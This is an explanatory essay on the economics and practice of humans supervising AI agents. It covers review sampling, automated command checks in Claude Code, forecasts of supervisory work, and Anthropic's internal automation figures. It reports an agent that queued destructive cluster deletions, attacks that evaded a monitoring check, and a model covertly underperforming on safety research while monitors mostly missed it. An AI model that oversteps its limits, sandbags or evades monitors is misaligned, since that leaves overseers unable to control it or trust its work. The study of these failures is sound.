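Sampling suits work that someone can still correct afterwards. If an agent makes 1,000 changes, ten of them faulty, and a reviewer who catches 60% of faults examines 50 of the changes, she will find 0.3 faults on average, and about three times in four she will find none. So a small sample gives little protection against any particular fault, though it would soon reveal an agent that got one change in five wrong. Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors in the agent's output, as Anthropic did with its testers, and giving reviewers who miss them a break or more training. They acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the results.

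Tests do the checking that needs no judgement, and repetition doesn't make them less reliable. The supervisor then does most of her thinking before the agent starts, because she has to foresee what could go wrong. If her tests for a refund button don't include refunding the same order twice, code that pays the customer twice will pass. A supervisor who treats a pass as proof that the code works is no longer checking for problems the tests don't cover.

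A second model can check every action an agent takes. Since August, Claude Code has used this kind of check by default in new sessions on most individual and team plans. If the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent tried to stop processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have cut off training jobs in progress. The check flagged the commands before they ran.

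The check has weaknesses that someone could exploit. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work, and the check missed 12% of them, or 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Those attacks were harder to catch than ordinary mistakes, so the figures are a poor guide to everyday error rates. A more general worry is that a model may overlook the same things as the agent it reviews, just as correspondence chess players who use the same engine share its blind spots. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its monitors mostly missed a model that was secretly doing worse work on some safety research.

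Having a person approve every command doesn't solve that problem, because the testers caught almost nothing that the check had missed. A person who audits finished work with no deadline, access to the logs and a reason to be suspicious might do better, but the experiment didn't test that. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. Users who have left everything else to the check will have little recent practice at reviewing. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that they regularly do some of the work without AI, though employers would have to accept slower output.

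## Forecasts of an economy in which most people supervise AI

Anthropic employees already spend much of their working day directing and checking AI agents. Several forecasters expect a large part of the workforce to do the same, but they disagree about why employers would still need people and for how long.

### The crane operator

Narayanan's keynote in AI as Normal Technology, which builds on an essay of the same name that he wrote with Sayash Kapoor, compares AI with electricity. Factory owners who simply replaced their steam engines with electric power gained little. The large gains took about 40 years, because owners first had to reorganise the factory floor, the jobs and the training. Narayanan expects AI to change work over decades too, and thinks the reorganisation of work around AI has hardly begun.

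He divides software development into deciding what to build, executing the plan, and delivering a product that someone understands well enough to take responsibility for. AI speeds up execution, which he estimates was only about a third of the work. He expects engineers, and later other professionals, to become more like crane operators, who control a machine that does the heavy lifting.

If he is right about the third, AI can save less time than it seems. A 30-day project with ten days of execution would still take 21 days if execution became ten times faster and nothing else changed. Each engineer would then produce 43% more, so a 43% rise in demand would keep everyone employed. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a similar bottleneck at Anthropic, where human code review is holding up work as Claude writes more.

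The calculation depends on the other 20 days staying as they are. Narayanan says AI isn't shortening them and may be adding to them. But delivery includes testing and review, and Anthropic's automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than its human testers did. If AI halved those 20 days as well, the project would take 11 days, and demand would have to grow 2.7 times to keep everyone employed.

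Narayanan's argument about reliability is stronger. An agent that is 70% accurate might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, or it might have a 30% chance of failing on any task. A company can safely automate the tasks the first agent always gets right, but somebody has to check everything the second one does. His team tested models that three leading companies released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability improved by only five to ten percentage points. He concludes that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, doing high-stakes work, and running without a person.

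That is a good reason to employ supervisors today, but it gives less support to Kasparov's shepherd prediction, because nobody can learn to predict a fault that appears at random. Narayanan also hopes that reliability will keep improving, which would make automation easier.

### Knowing what people want

Another argument for lasting supervision is that people know what they want. A machine may do every technical task better than they can and still produce something they have no use for. Economists would call this a comparative advantage, meaning that people gain by specialising in the work where the machine's relative lead is smallest, even if it is better at everything. As machines make fewer technical mistakes, supervisors would spend more of their time judging whether the result serves its purpose.

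Users of Claude Code behave roughly as this argument predicts, since they reject its plans far more often than its commands.

Knowing what one wants isn't necessarily a paid job, though. A traveller is the best judge of what she wants from a holiday, but nobody pays her to say so. A paid supervisor usually has to work out what somebody else wants, and a machine with a record of that person's past choices can compete with the supervisor at that. The argument also leaves open how many people an organisation needs, since one owner with clear aims could direct thousands of agents.

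### Cheap work and expensive checking

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) give a reason somebody might pay for supervision. They compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of having a person verify the result. Automation gets cheaper as computing power grows and knowledge accumulates. Verification takes human time and experience, and sometimes a long wait for the outcome. They use these two costs to sort work into four kinds.

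| | People can afford to verify it | People can't afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | "Safe Industrial Zone": machines work and people check | "Runaway Risk Zone": machines work and hidden errors build up |
| Hard to automate | "Human Artisan Zone": people do the work | "Pure Tacit Zone": people do the work, and others can't readily check it |

Chatbots and image generators spread early because users could judge the results in seconds. Agents with longer projects move work into the runaway zone, where machines can do the work but people can't easily check it. A company may still use them there because it keeps the gains while others bear part of the risk. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect verification to limit growth, and high returns for those who can verify work and cover the losses when it fails. Companies would organise work like a sandwich, with people setting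 the aim, machines doing the work, and people checking and underwriting the result.

They also think this arrangement is unstable. In what they call the "Missing Junior Loop", companies automate the routine work that would have taught beginners to verify. They cite research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI mostly replaced people's work, while employment held steady or grew where AI mostly assisted them.

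Experienced staff face the "Codifier's Curse", because recording their judgement helps to train their replacement. Kasparov's shepherd is especially exposed, because once she reports that a chess engine overvalues its bishops, the engine's maker can correct the fault, and her knowledge of it loses its value.

Catalini and colleagues suggest simulated practice for beginners, and tools that summarize an agent's work so that an expert can check more of it. The tools would help, but software that selects what the expert sees is already doing part of the verification. The researchers also warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because both may miss the same errors. That danger is real, but adding a human checker does not always solve it, since Anthropic's testers rarely caught what its automated check had missed.

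Scarcity doesn't guarantee good pay either, as post-editors have found, because many customers can't tell careful checking from careless checking. Nobody will pay much for verification unless someone loses money when it fails, which is why Catalini and colleagues want liability rules that make companies bear more of the risk.

### Who asks whom for help

Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, model how AI changes who supervises whom. Problems range in difficulty from 0 to 1, and a person with knowledge of 0.8 can solve the easiest 80%. "Workers" attempt problems and, when they get stuck, ask a more knowledgeable "solver". Each question takes up a fraction *h* of the time a worker spends on a problem. A solver can therefore support

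*n* = 1 / (*h*(1 − *z*))

workers with knowledge *z*. If a question takes a tenth of the time and workers solve 80% of problems by themselves, one solver can support 50 of them. This is another way to calculate fan-out, and it rises as workers get stuck less often.

AI adds a large supply of identical agents to this economy. Their effect depends on how much they know compared with people in each role, and on whether they can do the work themselves or only give advice.

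| Type of AI | Effect on people's work | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Works by itself, knows as much as a worker | Some workers become solvers, and the best solvers supervise AI | The most knowledgeable, and the least knowledgeable only if the AI is good enough |
| Works by itself, knows as much as a solver | Some solvers return to routine work, and AI helps the least knowledgeable workers | The most and the least knowledgeable |
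| Only gives advice | The least knowledgeable workers ask AI for help | Mainly the least knowledgeable |

The first row is close to the economy of supervisors that Kasparov predicted. In the second row, better AI partly reverses this arrangement, and many people ask the machine for help. Total output and inequality are both higher when AI can work by itself than when it can only advise, so a government that restricts AI's autonomy gives up some output for more equal pay.

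The model also shows how a supervisor's pay changes as AI improves. Let the AI's knowledge be *a* and hers be *s*, and let each solved problem be worth 1. With her help, each of her agents solves a share *s* of its problems. Renting an agent costs *a*, because that is what it would produce alone. She therefore earns

*n*(*s* − *a*) = (*s* − *a*) / (*h*(1 − *a*))

The table applies this to a supervisor who can solve 95% of problems and needs a tenth of the time to answer a question.

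| AI's knowledge | Agents she supervises | Her earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 25 | 8.8 |
| 0.80 | 50 | 7.5 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 5.0 |
| 0.94 | 167 | 1.7 |

She would earn 0.95 working alone. As the AI approaches her level, her pay as a supervisor falls slowly at first and then collapses, even though she supervises more agents than ever. Someone who could solve every problem would earn 10 throughout, so in this model supervisors' pay is safe only if the AI has no prospect of reaching their level.

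Ide and Talamàs assume that there are more problems worth attempting than people and machines can handle together, so everyone in their model has work. In an extension where computing power exceeds the available work, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed, while the most knowledgeable people still handle the problems it can't solve.

The model also assumes that a machine detects when it is stuck. This fits Waymo's requests to its remote assistants fairly well, but not the Uber car in Tempe. The model therefore leaves out the work of finding errors that the machine fails to detect, which is a large part of what Kasparov expected shepherds to do.

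### When better AI makes a supervisor more valuable

If an economic model measures knowledge on a single scale, an improving machine inevitably overtakes its supervisor. Real AI systems are better at some things than others, so *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) uses two dimensions of knowledge, with the machine stronger in one and the person in the other. The machine attempts each problem and passes those it can't solve to the supervisor. Under the paper's assumptions, the supervisor's wage equals the probability that she solves a problem when the AI has failed.

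Suppose the AI solves 70 of 100 problems and passes the other 30 to its human supervisor, who can solve 12 of them, a success rate of 40%. The AI then improves and can solve two of her 12 problems and ten of the 18 that neither could solve before. She now receives 18 problems and solves ten, or 56%. Fewer problems need a person, but her time is worth more because she spends less of it on problems she can't solve. If the AI had instead learned to solve six of her 12 and none of the others, she would have solved six of 24, or 25%.

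The usual test of human oversight compares the machine's results with and without a person. It measures how much the person improves the results, but it is a poor guide to what an hour of her time is worth. In the first case, her contribution fell from 12 solved problems per hundred to 10, while the value of her time rose.

Her higher wage depends on finding more work. With 18 referrals per hundred problems instead of 30, the same number of supervisors need 67% more problems to stay busy. The gain also disappears if she and the machine can fully combine what they know. Together they could then solve some of the problems that neither could solve alone, and improving the machine in its weaker dimension would take away only problems that it could already have solved with her help.

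### How long supervision might last

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on a podcast that software engineers and AI currently do better together than either does alone, but that this period may be "very brief" (summarised in Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'*). He cited the precedent of chess, where a person checking an engine's moves could once beat the engine alone.

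Chess supports his forecast about the direction of change better than his forecast about its speed, because people could still improve on their engines' play at least 12 years after the 2005 freestyle tournament.

Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei expects AI to displace only half of entry-level knowledge workers within five years because he allows for slow adoption. In early 2025 he also predicted that AI would write up to 90% of code within six to nine months, which turned out to be largely true at Anthropic itself. So he may be right about when AI becomes capable of a job, and Narayanan may still be right that most employers will take much longer to reorganise around it.

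Others in the industry also disagree. According to Platformer, Aaron Levie, the chief executive of Box, argues that the "last mile" of human labour will resist automation, while Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, believes AI is on its way to eliminating certain jobs.

People can stop supervising machines before the machines become perfect, because each remaining error costs more to find. Suppose a review costs £2 and the reviewer catches 60% of errors.

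| Machine's accuracy | Errors caught per 1,000 reviews | Cost of each error caught |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | £33 |
| 99% | 6 | £333 |
| 99.9% | 0.6 | £3,333 |

The table leaves out the errors that the reviewer introduces into correct outputs, so the real cost would be higher. An employer would stop paying people to check marketing emails long before it stopped paying them to check drug doses.

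Other machines may also take over much of the checking, as they have at Anthropic. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an automated monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion agent decisions that the company analysed from August. A separate system reviews finished work and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, of which the 50 or so with the highest priority go to a person. At an hour each, reading them would take about 50 hours a week, little more than one full-time job.

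Anthropic's engineers also supervise the agents they direct, and somebody has to design and audit the monitors. But the weekly figures only show how many machines a small human team can nominally oversee when software chooses which transcripts the team reads, not how many serious problems are in the other 99,950.

### How fast it is happening at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that frontier AI companies track how much of their AI research is done by AI. Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, a figure for August, Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The share had been below 1% in February, according to 杨 in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*.

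Claude led 26% of the work, meaning that it did most of a task from high-level instructions while a person supervised. This share is therefore an estimate of how far supervision has replaced doing the work by hand. More than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration with Claude, but Claude did none of it with full autonomy. About 30,000 agents were working in the company at the same time.

According to IT之家, Anthropic produced the estimate by drawing about 15,000 tasks from internal records, messages and documents from July and sorting them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. The company was therefore relying on its own product to judge how much that product had done. The rise could also look steeper than the underlying change, since a task just short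 of "AI leads" in February needed only a modest improvement to reach that rating.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the acceleration was due to AI, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). But METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations.

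Anthropic can introduce AI unusually easily because its work is digital and its staff build the tools they use. An insurer or a hospital could take far longer to make the same change. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, concludes that there is not enough evidence to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, let alone other work.

Still, six months is a short time for a quarter of a company's research work to shift to AI under human supervision, and it makes Narayanan's estimate of decades look slow for at least one kind of employer. The next level on Anthropic's scale is full autonomy, which has no supervisor. Two measurements six months apart can't show whether work will stay at the supervised level for years or pass through it in months.

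### One general machine or many specialised ones

Kasparov expected each machine to master its own closed system. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University, gave a fuller version of this idea, in which advanced AI would consist of many services for particular tasks, without needing a single general agent to do everything. Shepherds would do well in such a world because each service could have its own faults for them to learn.

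Companies have mostly chosen general models instead. Ide and Talamàs cite research from 2023 in which ChatGPT beat BloombergGPT, a model trained specifically on financial data, at various financial tasks, and GPT-4 beat specialised models on medical tests. They also cite a survey of about 100 large companies, in which 94% were using existing general models and 6% were building specialised ones. A company can rent computing power and run whichever model is best, so it would choose a weaker specialised model only if that model were much cheaper to run.

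This doesn't settle what people ought to build. In 2025 El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi, Lê-Nguyên Hoang and Mariame Tighanimine argued for specialised systems, partly for reasons of robustness and computer security. Narayanan's analysis of reliability also supports specialised systems, since a company that wants to automate high-stakes work without a person would, for now, have to give up generality.

Drexler's picture is also still partly accurate, because companies give general models narrow jobs. One copy of a model may write code while another screens its commands, each with its own instructions and permissions. An organisation chart could show these copies as separate services, but they may share the model's faults, so a person who supervises several of them could face the same error in all of them at once.

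A widely used general model probably needs fewer experts in its faults than a thousand specialised programs would, because what one person learns about it could help every user, and its maker can correct a fault for all of them at once. Most supervisors would then be experts in subjects such as contracts, tumours or tax, all using the same model.

### Ability, duty and employment

Forecasts that most people will supervise AI tend to combine the claims that people can supervise it, that they should, and that many will earn a living from it. Evidence for one claim is often weak evidence for the others.

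Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that AI must not improve itself without human oversight while researchers remain unsure how to align it (make it act as people intend). Narayanan objects even to well-aligned AI owning and running companies, on the grounds that this would harm human dignity and democratic government.

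Neither argument shows that people can do the job. If 30,000 agents produce more than anyone can review, hiring more reviewers may not be enough, and a company that takes the duty seriously may have to run fewer agents or develop them more slowly. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has called for a verifiable way for laboratories in several countries to slow or pause development together. Such a pause might improve oversight without creating any oversight jobs.

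Skill at supervising machines doesn't create jobs either. Correspondence chess players have skillfully supervised engines for decades, mostly as a hobby. Employment depends on demand and on fan-out, the number of agents one person can supervise. If one supervisor with agents can do what ten people used to do by hand, demand has to grow tenfold to keep all ten employed. Narayanan points out that software has grown by far more than that. Successive tools each made programmers nearly ten times as productive, yet the number of people employed in software engineering rose roughly 10,000-fold over the same period. In translation, by contrast, machines now handle an enormous volume of text, while the number of American translators and interpreters has barely changed in a decade.

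Catalini and colleagues discuss a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which AI eventually takes over every task that growth depends on. Total wages don't fall below their earlier level, but labour's share of national income shrinks towards zero. People could still have jobs, perhaps as supervisors, but living standards would no longer depend on their work.

Catalini and colleagues reject that conclusion because Restrepo's model leaves out the cost of verification. They argue that unchecked agents would use real resources on output that scores well on every measure but doesn't do what people wanted. If so, the economy would badly need supervisors. But these failures could take years to show up in a company's accounts, and until then the company would have little reason to hire supervisors.
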